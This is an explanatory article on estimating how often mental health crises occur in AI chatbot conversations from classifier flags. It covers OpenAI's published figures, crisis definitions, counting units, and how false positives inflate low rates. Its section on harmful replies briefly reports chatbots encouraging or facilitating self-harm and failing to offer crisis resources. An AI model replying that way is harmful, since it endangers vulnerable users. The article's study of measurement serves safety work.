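# Estimating How Often Rare Crisis Episodes Occur in AI Conversations from Classifier Flags

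## The published figures and the terms needed to read them

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. Estimates like these start with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It scans conversations and flags those that seem to contain suicidal intent, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions), mania (abnormally high energy and mood) or heavy emotional dependence on the chatbot. Staff could not read the conversations of several hundred million people, so the estimates start from the classifier's output, including its mistakes.

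OpenAI did not look for such conversations at first. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The percentages came later, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), with one figure for users and one for messages in each of three categories:

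| Category | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs of an emergency) | 0.01% (same wording) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% (potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT) | 0.03% (same wording) |

The user and message columns don't always measure the same thing. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The message figure also includes implicit signs and ideation, which means thoughts of suicide with or without a plan. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't give the number of messages a suicidal user sends.

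The unit in the user column is the user-week, meaning one user active in a given week. A person in crisis for three consecutive weeks counts once in each week. OpenAI gave no head counts, but journalists calculated them from the percentages. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the percentages by roughly 800 million weekly users to get 560,000 people with possible psychotic symptoms and 1.2 million with suicidal tendencies.

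### What OpenAI disclosed and what it left out

OpenAI uses detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to describe the properties of sensitive conversations and the replies it does and does not want from the model. The mental health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania as well as weaker signals such as isolated delusions. The emotional reliance taxonomy distinguishes healthy use from an exclusive attachment that interferes with a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. OpenAI published a few sentences about each taxonomy but not the full text, so an outsider cannot work out how a given conversation would be classified.

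Two footnotes are important for interpreting the figures. One describes a trade-off between precision (how often the flagged conversations really are unsafe) and recall (what fraction of the unsafe conversations the system finds). OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall. In the other, OpenAI warns that the categories overlap, because one user can show signs of both self-harm and emotional reliance. The sum of the three user figures, 0.37%, is therefore an upper limit on the combined share. If the same people made up all three groups, the combined share would be 0.15%.

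OpenAI also called its analysis initial and cautioned that the estimates "may change materially" as its taxonomies, methods and users' behaviour change, and that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. It noted that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can shift the reported numbers considerably.

That warning is fair, but OpenAI did not publish the numbers a reader would need to act on it. It left out the classifier's error rates, the number of users or conversations behind the percentages, and a confidence interval (a range that expresses the uncertainty due to sampling). It also did not explain whether 0.15% is the raw share of users the system flagged or a share already corrected for false positives, which is a very different quantity.

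Readers could easily mistake other numbers in the post for the missing ones. The sample sizes it gives (677, 630 and 507) are for expert comparisons of two models' replies. The 71–77% agreement rate between clinicians is for judgments of whether a reply was desirable, not whether a user was in crisis. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released the same day, also reports on replies, using other AI models to grade ChatGPT's responses to difficult conversations. It contains no information about the classifier behind the prevalence figures.

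Developers can publish this sort of information. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), on a crisis-message filter from the health company Verily, includes a table of the filter's misclassifications (n = 898) and a projection of how precision changes with the share of messages that involve a crisis. Readers can use the projection to look up roughly what fraction of flags would be correct in a different population.

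### Updates since October 2025

OpenAI has returned to the subject several times, mostly to report how well its models respond. The first follow-up, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (12 November 2025), includes early measurements of how often the model gave an undesired reply in a sensitive situation. They come from A/B tests, in which different groups of users get different versions of a product. OpenAI reported only the direction of each change, such as a slight improvement on mental health with low statistical confidence. It explained that the measurements had "wide error bars" because the events were so rare and the tests fairly small. This explanation helps in judging the October figures, which were published without error bars.

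The November document also shows, probably by accident, how much a score can change when the model being scored does not. In October, OpenAI scored the August version of its default model at 0.507 on emotional reliance. In November, it scored what it labelled as the same version at 0.688. The most likely reason is a change in the test conversations or the grading, since OpenAI had said in October that the tests were new and might evolve. These scores are for replies rather than counts of users, but a count of users also depends on a taxonomy and a grader.

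OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the number of weekly users had passed 900 million by February 2026, but it gives no new percentages. Applying the old 0.15% to the new total would give 1.35 million people, adding 150,000 to the earlier count without any new measurement of conversations.

Two OpenAI publications in May 2026 described changes to testing and detection. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the share of the model's messages that complied with policy in long conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Nine days later, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation into later ones for a limited time, so ChatGPT can now respond to a risk that is visible only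 across separate conversations. Neither document updates the share of users affected. But if OpenAI's counts draw on the same signals, the new method could raise the weekly percentage without any change in users' behavior.

Test scores can't replace the missing update. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) against reading its results on hard cases involving users under 18 as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. It picks those cases because they are difficult.

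Papers published in 2026 still used the October 2025 figures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (April 2026) applies the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning or intent to American users of all the main AI platforms, on the stated assumption that people behave alike on each of them. The result depends more on that assumption as ChatGPT's share of users falls, and that share fell from around 80% to around 60% over 2024 and 2025. *An Echo Chamber of One* (August 2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, uses the 0.07% figure to indicate scale, though it calls the true scale unclear and notes that the figure does not separate psychosis from delusions associated with AI use.

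### Flags, episodes and the two-by-two table

An episode is a stretch of one user's conversation that meets a written definition of crisis, such as explicit suicidal planning. A flag is a classifier's positive output on a message, a conversation or a user. It is a reason to suspect an episode, but it may be wrong.

Take a hypothetical service with 100,000 user-weeks, of which 100 contain an episode. The numbers are invented and describe no real system.

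| | Episode | No episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 99,780 | 99,800 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

From this table:

- True prevalence, written θ, is the share of units that meet the definition: 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%.
- Apparent prevalence is the share that the classifier flags, before any correction: 200 out of 100,000, or 0.2%.
- Sensitivity, written r and also known as recall, is the share of true episodes that the classifier flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
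- The false positive rate, written f, is the share of units without an episode that the classifier flags anyway: 120 out of 99,900, or about 0.12%. Medical papers often give its complement, specificity, which here is about 99.88%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged units that are true episodes: 80 out of 200, or 40%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false. Both are calculated from the same 120 falsely flagged user-weeks. The false positive rate divides them by all user-weeks without an episode, which gives 0.12%, while the share of flags that are false divides them by all flagged user-weeks, which gives 60%. The two figures differ so much because episodes are rare. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a specificity above 99.8% for a classifier whose flags are mostly wrong.

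In practice the company has only the right-hand column, which shows that it flagged 200 user-weeks and did not flag 99,800. To fill in the other cells, somebody has to decide which user-weeks really contained an episode. The judgement or measurement they treat as the truth is the reference standard. Without one, the 200 flags could correspond to 200 episodes, 100 or 20. With one, the company can multiply the 200 flags by a precision of 0.40 and divide by a sensitivity of 0.80 to get 100 episodes. OpenAI discussed precision and recall in its footnote but did not publish a value for either.

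### Detecting and counting

Most classifiers give each conversation a score, and whoever runs them picks a threshold above which a conversation is flagged. A lower threshold catches more episodes but also raises more false alarms. The best threshold depends on what the flag is for.

When a flag triggers help, the right threshold depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so a low threshold makes sense. Suppose the hypothetical service lowers its threshold until it catches 95 of the 100 episodes but also raises 905 false alarms. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each one only shows someone a helpline message.

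A low threshold may not suit human review, because reviewers have limited time. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that the company sends the conversations of users who plan to harm others to a small team that can ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a similar team there could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Such a backlog pushes the threshold up, regardless of how many people are in danger.

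Alerts to parents raise the opposite worry, that an alert will never arrive. Chakarian (2026) covered a report of that failure in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* pointed out that outsiders do not know how often it happens.

Someone who wants to count episodes, rather than detect them, doesn't need to know which users the classifier got wrong, provided that the errors are known. The low threshold above flags 1,000 user-weeks, and publishing that number as the prevalence would overstate it tenfold. Suppose that at a much higher threshold, the classifier finds 50 of the 100 episodes and wrongly flags 50 other user-weeks. It is then a poor detector, but it flags 100 user-weeks, which matches the true total by luck. The match could disappear the next month if a new trend in fiction writing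 causes more false alarms while the number of episodes stays the same. Anyone counting episodes therefore needs to measure the errors at a fixed threshold more than to reduce them, and to measure them again whenever the classifier or the population changes.

In its footnote, OpenAI accepts false positives to improve recall, which fits the goal of detection. OpenAI did not specify whether the weekly percentages came from the system that triggers help or from a separate one built for measurement.

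To estimate how often episodes occur, an analyst first writes down what counts as an episode and works out how much false positives could inflate a rate this low. The analyst then chooses a reference standard, followed by a sample of conversations to label. After the conversations are labeled, the analyst corrects the count for the classifier's errors and, if there are several imperfect detectors, combines them. The weekly figure is worth interpreting only after these steps, and the lab must still decide which details to publish with it.

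## Deciding what counts as an episode

Researchers define a mental health crisis in different ways. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) describes it as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's capacity to cope. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) uses the term for an acute, time-sensitive state, such as imminent self-harm, and separates it from a diagnosis, which depends on symptoms over a longer period. Both definitions describe a person's condition, but someone labelling transcripts sees only what the person typed, so a definition for counting episodes has to specify which statements qualify and in what circumstances. The analyst has to settle this before running any classifier, because each choice changes what the classifier is supposed to measure.

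### Which signs qualify

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies the conversations of 19 people, most of whom reported psychological harm from using chatbots. It counts a message as suicidal only if the user expresses an explicit present or future intent, desire or plan to kill or seriously physically harm themselves. Statements about other people, past intent and figures of speech don't count, and the paper's example of a message to reject is a set of song lyrics.

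Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition in *Beyond Simulations*. Four of the six authors work for the maker of Ash, a mental health chatbot, and the team wrote a long prompt for a language model to judge whole Ash sessions. Under that prompt, veiled death wishes, talk of being a burden and growing hopelessness can together justify a flag without any explicit statement. The team included these signs because people with suicidal thoughts often talk about them indirectly. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later sent only the symbols, Ash's safety classifier was not triggered, although the chatbot itself interpreted them correctly.

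The two rules can classify nearly identical words differently. Moore and colleagues give "I don't want to be here anymore. I feel too sad" as an example of a suicidal message. Stamatis and colleagues would leave "Sometimes I don't want to be here anymore" unflagged unless the context pointed to death, because it may be about a bad situation. Their prompt isn't entirely consistent. It treats explicit statements about wanting to die as direct evidence, but later classes "I want to die" as passive ideation that needs something more, such as a plan.

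A novelist, a nursing student, a worried parent and someone quoting another person can all write about suicide without being in danger. An analyst counting users in crisis should leave them out, but some people describe their own situation through a character, and a labeller can't always tell. Moore and colleagues needed many rounds of revision before their language model could separate roleplay from sincere statements reasonably well. One workable rule is to count fiction only when the user, speaking outside the story, connects it to themselves, though this will miss some real cases.

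Past events need a cut-off date. Read literally, a rule that excludes past intent also excludes a user who attempted suicide last night.

### A 23-fold gap from one set of conversations

McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, measured how much the definition matters. They ran one classifier, built on a language model, over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection called WildChat-4.8M. The classifier scored each conversation 0 (absent), 1 (limited or peripheral) or 2 (central) in four domains:

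- topicality, or how central mental health is to the conversation;
- intent, or how far the user is seeking help or guidance;
- clinical language, meaning terms for diagnoses and treatments;
- affective risk, or the severity of distress or crisis.

They then counted the conversations that were "mental health related" under two definitions.

| Definition | Requirement | Conversations | Share (95% confidence interval) |
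|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | An identifiable real person takes part and explicitly seeks help for a psychological problem | 1,317 | 0.21% (0.20–0.22%) |
| Expansive | Topicality score of 1 or 2 | 30,394 | 4.90% (4.84–4.95%) |

The second figure is 23 times the first. The confidence intervals don't reflect this difference because they cover only sampling error, and they are at most about a tenth of a percentage point wide.

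Neither figure measures how often crises occur, because neither definition uses the affective risk score. The conservative count can include someone asking for help with mild exam nerves, and it can miss someone who mentions a suicide plan without asking for anything. The 0.21% figure is therefore not evidence for OpenAI's 0.15%, which counts users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

To validate the classifier, two of the researchers independently labelled 370 randomly selected conversations as mental-health related or not. They agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.65 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A third researcher, who could not see their ratings, settled the 22 disagreements. Against the final labels, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 67%. Of the conversations it did not flag, 98% were unrelated to mental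 health.

We can learn very little about the conservative definition from these numbers, because at a rate of 0.21%, a random sample of 370 would contain on average less than one conversation that met it. Together, the numbers also imply that the classifier flagged about 50 of the 370 conversations, or 14%, whereas the expansive definition picked out 4.9% of the full set, which would be about 18 in 370. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. Perhaps the sample came from a different pool, or the yes-or-no output in the validation was looser than the topicality rule. The main text of the article doesn't give the reason, and anyone who wants to correct the prevalence figures with these error rates would need to know it.

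McBain and colleagues recommend that future studies report three tiers separately: crisis or high-risk conversations, clinically framed conversations, and broad emotional or interpersonal ones. Crisis conversations need reliable detection and escalation, clinical ones need checks on accuracy and referral, and emotional ones need attention to emotional dependence and to whether replies suit the user's developmental stage. The recommendation seems right, and following it would have prevented the comparison that opens their article, between OpenAI's 0.01% of messages and a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. The article doesn't give a count for the crisis tier.

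WildChat is also a poor sample of ordinary users. Its creators offered free access to GPT models through the developer site Hugging Face to people who agreed to share their conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot conversations, and programming made up 14.5% and 5.1%. Overall, WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Much of the later WildChat traffic was large batches of prompts built from identical templates rather than conversation.

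The surplus of creative writing probably widened the 23-fold gap. A short story about a depressed detective can pass the topicality test even though no real person is seeking help. On a service with less fiction, the two definitions might give closer results, though there is no reason to expect them to agree.

### Messages, conversations and user-weeks

Even with a fixed list of signs, the rate depends on whether the unit is a message, a conversation or a user. In one week on a hypothetical service, 10,000 users hold 50,000 conversations and write 500,000 messages. The classifier flags 200 messages and, for simplicity, every flag is correct. In the first case, four users write 160 of the flagged messages across 36 conversations, and ten others write the other 40 across 14 conversations. In the second case, 100 users each write two flagged messages in a single conversation.

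| Unit | Total in the week | A few users write most flagged messages | 100 users write two each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 500,000 | 200 (0.04%) | 200 (0.04%) |
| Conversations with a flag | 50,000 | 50 (0.10%) | 100 (0.20%) |
| User-weeks with a flag | 10,000 | 14 (0.14%) | 100 (1.00%) |

Both cases have the same message rate, but their user-week rates differ by a factor of seven. A reader who sees only the message rate can't tell whether 14 people are in crisis or 100.

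Real usage tends to be lopsided. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, one participant's conversations contained 121,415 of the 391,562 messages (31%), and five participants' conversations contained 70%. Those participants are not typical users, but Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern among roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most of their classifiers of emotional cues, the majority of users triggered the classifier rarely or never, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations.

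Counting units larger than a message also requires a rule for combining flags. In part of their work, Phang and colleagues marked a conversation as positive if any message in it was flagged, and they warned that this can bias long conversations towards false positives. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, and that the errors are independent. A harmless conversation of 14 messages then has a 1.4% chance of a false flag, while one of 1,000 messages has a 63% chance. False flags are also more likely in the user-weeks of people who write a lot.

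Even papers about the same data can use different units. Phang and colleagues reported results per conversation for a trial with 981 participants, while a companion paper on that trial reported them per message.

### When two conversations are one episode

Conversation boundaries don't reliably show where an episode starts and ends, because some people open a new conversation for every thought while others keep one going for months. Participants in Moore and colleagues' study had between 1 and 984 conversations each. Even a single conversation can be ambiguous, because ChatGPT stores a new branch whenever a user edits a message or asks for a different reply. Moore and colleagues kept one branch per conversation, so their count could miss messages that users later rewrote.

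Stamatis and colleagues judge each session separately. Their language model can use earlier sessions as background, but it may flag a session only for something in that session. This prevents a crisis in one session from causing every later session to be flagged, but a crisis that continues over five sessions can still be counted five times.

The audit includes two self-harm cases where the episode boundary matters. In both sessions, Ash failed to offer crisis resources. In one case, Ash recommended the US crisis line 988 two sessions later. In the other, the user received crisis resources seven days before the session and again three days after it. Both cases are failures if counted by session. If an episode could span ten days, the second user would have received crisis resources twice during it.

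To count episodes, an analyst needs a gap rule, such as treating two qualifying messages as part of the same episode if they are no more than seven days apart. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, but labellers can apply it.

Counting user-weeks avoids the gap rule but creates a smaller problem at the boundary between weeks. A crisis that runs from Sunday night to Monday morning falls into two user-weeks, and the time zone determines where that boundary falls. The length of the period matters more. If 14 of 10,000 users are in crisis in each of four weeks, the four-week figure is 0.14% if they are the same people every week and 0.56% if they are different people each week. The weekly figure is 0.14% in both cases, so multiplying it by 52 doesn't give a yearly figure.

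### Who is in the denominator

OpenAI's percentages refer to "users active in a given week", but OpenAI does not specify who counts as a user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of general usage, classified messages by topic. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, the messages came only from logged-in adults on consumer plans, which excludes minors, business accounts and anyone using ChatGPT without logging in. It is unclear whether the crisis figures cover the same population.

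The effect of excluding a group of users depends on the group. Suppose 15 of 10,000 weekly users are in crisis, which is 0.15%. If 2,000 of them are business accounts with no crisis conversations, excluding those accounts raises the rate to 0.19%, even though the number of people in crisis is the same. Excluding minors removes people from both the numerator and the denominator, so the rate could rise or fall. It would also hide a group that many readers particularly care about.

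Someone with separate work and personal accounts counts as two users, and if they mention suicide on only one account, the rate comes out too low. When people chat without logging in, there may be no reliable way to link one person's conversations. For WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson had to treat each scrambled IP address as a user, knowing that one person may have several addresses and that several people may share one. They removed addresses that looked shared, which excluded 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total.

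Filters applied for other reasons also change the denominator. Stamatis and colleagues included only sessions with at least three messages from users who had agreed to share data for research. Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English. These restrictions are sensible, but the resulting rates describe only the people and conversations left after filtering.

### Users in crisis and harmful replies

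The number of users in crisis is often confused with the number of conversations in which the chatbot responded badly, which can be much smaller. Clinicians working with Stamatis and colleagues read 600 randomly chosen Ash sessions and found suicidal or self-harm content in six (1%). In the larger audit of 20,000 sessions, the team found three (0.015%) that had such content and in which the user received no crisis resources. There may have been more, because clinicians in that audit read only sessions that the language model had flagged and the safety classifier had missed. A headline could present either figure as the rate of dangerous conversations, although 1% is the share of sessions that involve risk and 0.015% is the share that involve risk without help.

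Harmful replies can also occur outside crisis conversations. In Moore and colleagues' codebook, a reply that encourages or enables self-harm counts even when the user has not clearly indicated any wish to self-harm. The failure in the Ash audit, the absence of a hotline number, differs from encouragement, and a reply that includes the number can still be harmful.

Chatbot replies may also be harder to label than user messages. Two members of Moore's team checked every user message that their language model had marked as suicidal, and confirmed 69. The team also reports that the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9% of such messages, but they did not check all the replies by hand. In their validation sample, a majority of the human raters agreed with the language model on only three of the ten replies it had marked as facilitating self-harm. The 9.9% figure is therefore much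 less reliable than the count of 69, and may well be too high.

The two kinds of figure can't be combined to find the share of users who were in crisis and got a bad reply. OpenAI's automated grading scored its updated model as 91% compliant on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test too, so the remaining 9% can't be applied to the 0.15% of weekly users. Because the two counts are separate, OpenAI's estimated 65% fall in non-compliant replies about suicide could also happen without any change in how many users are suicidal.

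### A definition two labellers can apply

Here is one way to settle these questions for a count of user-weeks with explicit suicidal planning or intent. Psychosis, mania and emotional reliance would each need a separate definition.

1. The unit is one account that sent at least one message between Monday and Sunday, in Coordinated Universal Time. The count includes all account types and reports minors and business accounts separately. It excludes logged-out use.
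2. A user-week is positive if, in at least one message that week, the user states an intention to kill themselves, describes a plan or preparations to do so, or reports a suicide attempt from the previous seven days.
3. The statement must be about the user. Statements about other people, quotations, research questions, fiction and roleplay qualify only if the user applies them to themselves in their own voice.
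4. A wish to die without a stated intention, plan or preparation goes into a separate category for ideation.
5. Labellers read everything the user and the chatbot wrote that week. They use earlier messages only to work out what a word or symbol means.
6. A later denial does not cancel an earlier statement of intent.
7. The quality of the chatbot's reply has no effect on the label.
8. Labellers who can't decide mark the user-week as unclear, and the analyst reports how many there were.

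Some invented messages show how the rules work when the user writes nothing else relevant that week:

| Message | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to kill myself on Saturday." | Positive | 2 |
| "I tried to end my life last night." | Positive | 2 |
| "I was going to do it tonight, I had it all planned. I promise I won't now." | Positive | 2 and 6 |
| "I want to die." | Ideation | 4 |
| "My brother says he's going to kill himself." | Negative | 3 |
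| "Write a scene where Anna plans her suicide." | Negative | 3 |
| "Anna is me. I'm doing what she does." | Positive if Anna plans her suicide earlier that week, otherwise unclear | 3, 5 and 8 |

Others could reasonably choose different rules. Rule 6, for example, differs from Stamatis and colleagues' prompt, which usually leaves a session unflagged after an explicit denial, even if passive ideation is present. They worry that flagging someone who is not suicidal damages trust, but this matters less for a count the user never sees.

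Before the definition is used, two labellers should apply it separately to the same pilot conversations, discuss every disagreement and rewrite the rules that caused it. Moore and colleagues did this for three rounds and reduced 53 candidate codes to 28. Their human raters reached a kappa of 0.86 on suicidal messages, compared with 0.61 across all codes. That comes from only 20 messages, but it suggests that people can agree fairly well when the rule requires an explicit statement. McBain and colleagues also used pilot conversations, and fixed their criteria before validating the classifier. This order matters because editing the definition after seeing the result can change the result several-fold.

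## How false positives inflate a low rate

Even with a good definition of which user-weeks count, the classifier will flag some that don't qualify and miss some that do. When episodes are rare, the false flags distort the total far more than the misses.

### Apparent prevalence and precision

Take N user-weeks. A share θ of them contain an episode, and the classifier flags a fraction r of these, which gives rθN correct flags. The other (1 − θ)N contain no episode, but the classifier flags a fraction f of them anyway, which gives f(1 − θ)N false flags. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the apparent prevalence:

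apparent prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision:

precision = rθ / [rθ + f(1 − θ)]

To find how far the apparent prevalence is from the truth, subtract θ from it and divide by θ:

relative error = f/θ − (1 − r + f)

A relative error of +1, or +100%, means the figure is double the true rate. Misses affect only the second term, and they can bring the error no lower than −100%, which happens when a classifier misses every episode and raises no false alarms. The first term has no upper limit, because f/θ doubles each time θ halves.

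*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula at Pinterest to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks the site's rules. In its example, θ and f are both 0.1% and r is 90%, so the measured rate is 90% too high. The team therefore writes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum recall.

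### One classifier at two rates

Suppose a service has 800 million weekly users and a classifier with 80% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate. The table compares a rare condition with a more common one.

| | θ = 0.05% | θ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Users with an episode | 400,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Correct flags | 320,000 | 6,400,000 |
| False flags | 799,600 | 792,000 |
| All flags | 1,119,600 | 7,192,000 |
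| Apparent prevalence | 0.14% | 0.90% |
| Precision | 29% | 89% |
| Relative error | +180% | −10% |

The number of false flags is almost the same in both columns, because nearly all users are free of an episode in both. At 1%, the false flags add modestly to 6.4 million correct ones, and the classifier is adequate for most purposes. At 0.05%, they outnumber the correct flags by more than two to one, and the total of 1.12 million flagged users is 2.8 times the true number in crisis. The classifier overstates the true rate θ when it is below f/(1 − r + f), which is about 0.5% here, and understates it when it is higher.

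Raising the classifier's sensitivity from 80% to 100% would make the estimate less accurate, because the apparent prevalence would rise from 0.14% to 0.15%, while the true prevalence is 0.05%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% and leaving the sensitivity at 80% would bring the apparent prevalence to 0.05%, but only because the number of false flags would happen to equal the number of missed episodes, at 80,000 each.

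The false positive rate also sets a minimum for the apparent rate. If nobody on the service were in crisis, the classifier would still flag 800,000 people, or 0.1%. If the true rate doubled from 0.05% to 0.1%, the apparent weekly rate would rise by only 29%, from 0.14% to 0.18%.

Psychiatrists encountered this problem when trying to predict suicide. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate the limits of predicting any infrequent event. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* describes a later study of 4,800 patients admitted to a US veterans' hospital. Many of the measures correlated with later suicides and suicide attempts, but every method of identifying individuals missed many cases and produced too many false positives to be workable. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*,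 similarly argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of software that detects computer break-ins.

In its October 2025 footnote, OpenAI compared the problem to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. By the precision formula, at least half of the flags are correct only if f is no more than rθ/(1 − θ). For the disease in OpenAI's example, the test needs a specificity of at least 99.99%, even if it misses nobody who is sick. For the hypothetical service at θ = 0.05%, the classifier needs at least 99.96%.

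### False positive rates of real classifiers

The 0.1% in the worked case is optimistic. Stamatis and colleagues tested their language model against clinicians' labels on the 600 random Ash sessions. It flagged all six sessions with suicidal or self-harm content, along with five of the 594 others, for a false positive rate of 0.8% (99.2% specificity). Only six of its 11 flags were correct. That may be acceptable on a mental health app, where 1% of sessions contain such content and a clinician reads the flags. If the same error rates held on a general chatbot where the true rate was 0.05%, about 6% of flags would be correct and the apparent prevalence would be 18 times too high. The 0.8% is based on only five false positives, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.3% to 1.9%.

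False positive rates also depend heavily on the test material. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* compares Verily's crisis filter with a general moderation tool from OpenAI on two sets of messages and projects each tool's precision for a service where 0.5% of messages involve a crisis.

| Filter | Test messages | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Projected precision at 0.5% |
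|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 1,800 simulated | 99.0% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Verily | 794 from an NVIDIA dataset | 98.2% | 14.1% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | 1,800 simulated | 41.9% | 0.1% | 68% |
| OpenAI moderation | 794 from an NVIDIA dataset | 88.2% | 10.1% | 4.2% |

On the simulated messages, OpenAI's tool missed more than half of the crises but still had higher projected precision than Verily's filter, because it raised one false alarm in 900 messages and Verily's raised seven. With so few false alarms, the projection is uncertain, and the interval around OpenAI's projected precision of 68% runs from 30% to 95%.

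Both filters had a much higher false positive rate on the NVIDIA messages, although OpenAI's tool also caught far more of the crises there. One likely reason is that the simulated non-crisis messages were easy to distinguish from a suicide threat, since they dealt with appointments, insurance, lab results and other routine health matters. The NVIDIA subset focused on suicide and self-harm, so its harmless messages were probably much closer to the harmful ones. Neither set resembles a week of ordinary chatbot use, so neither false positive rate should go into the formula for a general chatbot.

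Even when a classifier's specificity is fairly high, false positives can make up most of a low estimated rate. McBain and colleagues reported a specificity of 95%, which means a false positive rate of about 5%, as large as their expansive estimate of 4.90%. False positives alone could account for that whole estimate, although it is unclear whether the same error rate applies to the expansive definition.

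### What classifiers wrongly flag

Companies that run chatbots have published little about their false alarms. Some of the best evidence comes from American schools, which use software to scan what students write on school accounts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a program called Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The alerts also cover violence and nudity, so the two-thirds figure is not an error rate for suicide detection.

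Idioms can also cause false positives. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a Lawrence student whom administrators questioned after the student wrote "gonna die" about running a fitness test in Crocs. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports false alarms in Vancouver, Washington, over an essay on the importance of consent, a joking chat between friends and a short story with a mildly violent scene.

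Language models can use context better than keyword filters, but they make similar mistakes. *Not Everything Is Online Grooming* (Prosser and Edwards, 2024) collected 3,840 answers from six popular models about conversations between real people, and found that the models could label even the most harmless ones as grooming. Those models are now old, and the study looked at grooming rather than crisis episodes, but a prompt that asks a model to look for a particular danger may well make the model more likely to report it.

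Some false flags are borderline cases. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that their labeller's false positives were rarely benign and mostly came close to breaking a rule without doing so. A count of suicidal planning could have the same problem if the classifier often flags people who say they want to die but mention no plan. Many of them are in real distress, and a company may want to help them, but they don't belong in a figure for explicit planning or intent.

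### From messages to users

False flags add up over a user's week as they do over a long conversation, so even a tiny error rate per message can matter. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and that each error is independent of the others. If a user counts as flagged after any flagged message, someone who sends m harmless messages in a week has this chance of a false flag:

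1 − (1 − 0.00001)^m

For small values, this is roughly m divided by 100,000.

| Messages in the week | Chance of a false flag |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 4.9% |

If everyone sends 100 messages a week, a specificity of 99.999% per message produces the 0.1% false positive rate of the worked case. That was enough to make a rate of 0.05% look like 0.14%.

False positives can make heavy users look more at risk than they are. Suppose one group of users sends 100 messages a week and another sends 1,000, that 0.05% of each group are in crisis, and that the classifier catches 80% of them. The apparent rates are 0.14% and about 1.0%. An analyst who assumed every flag was correct would conclude that heavy users were about seven times as likely to be in crisis, and might blame heavy use for the difference.

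A small group of heavy users can also make up a large share of the users wrongly flagged. Suppose 90% of users send 20 messages a week, 9% send 200 and 1% send 2,000. The heaviest 1% then make up about 35% of wrongly flagged users.

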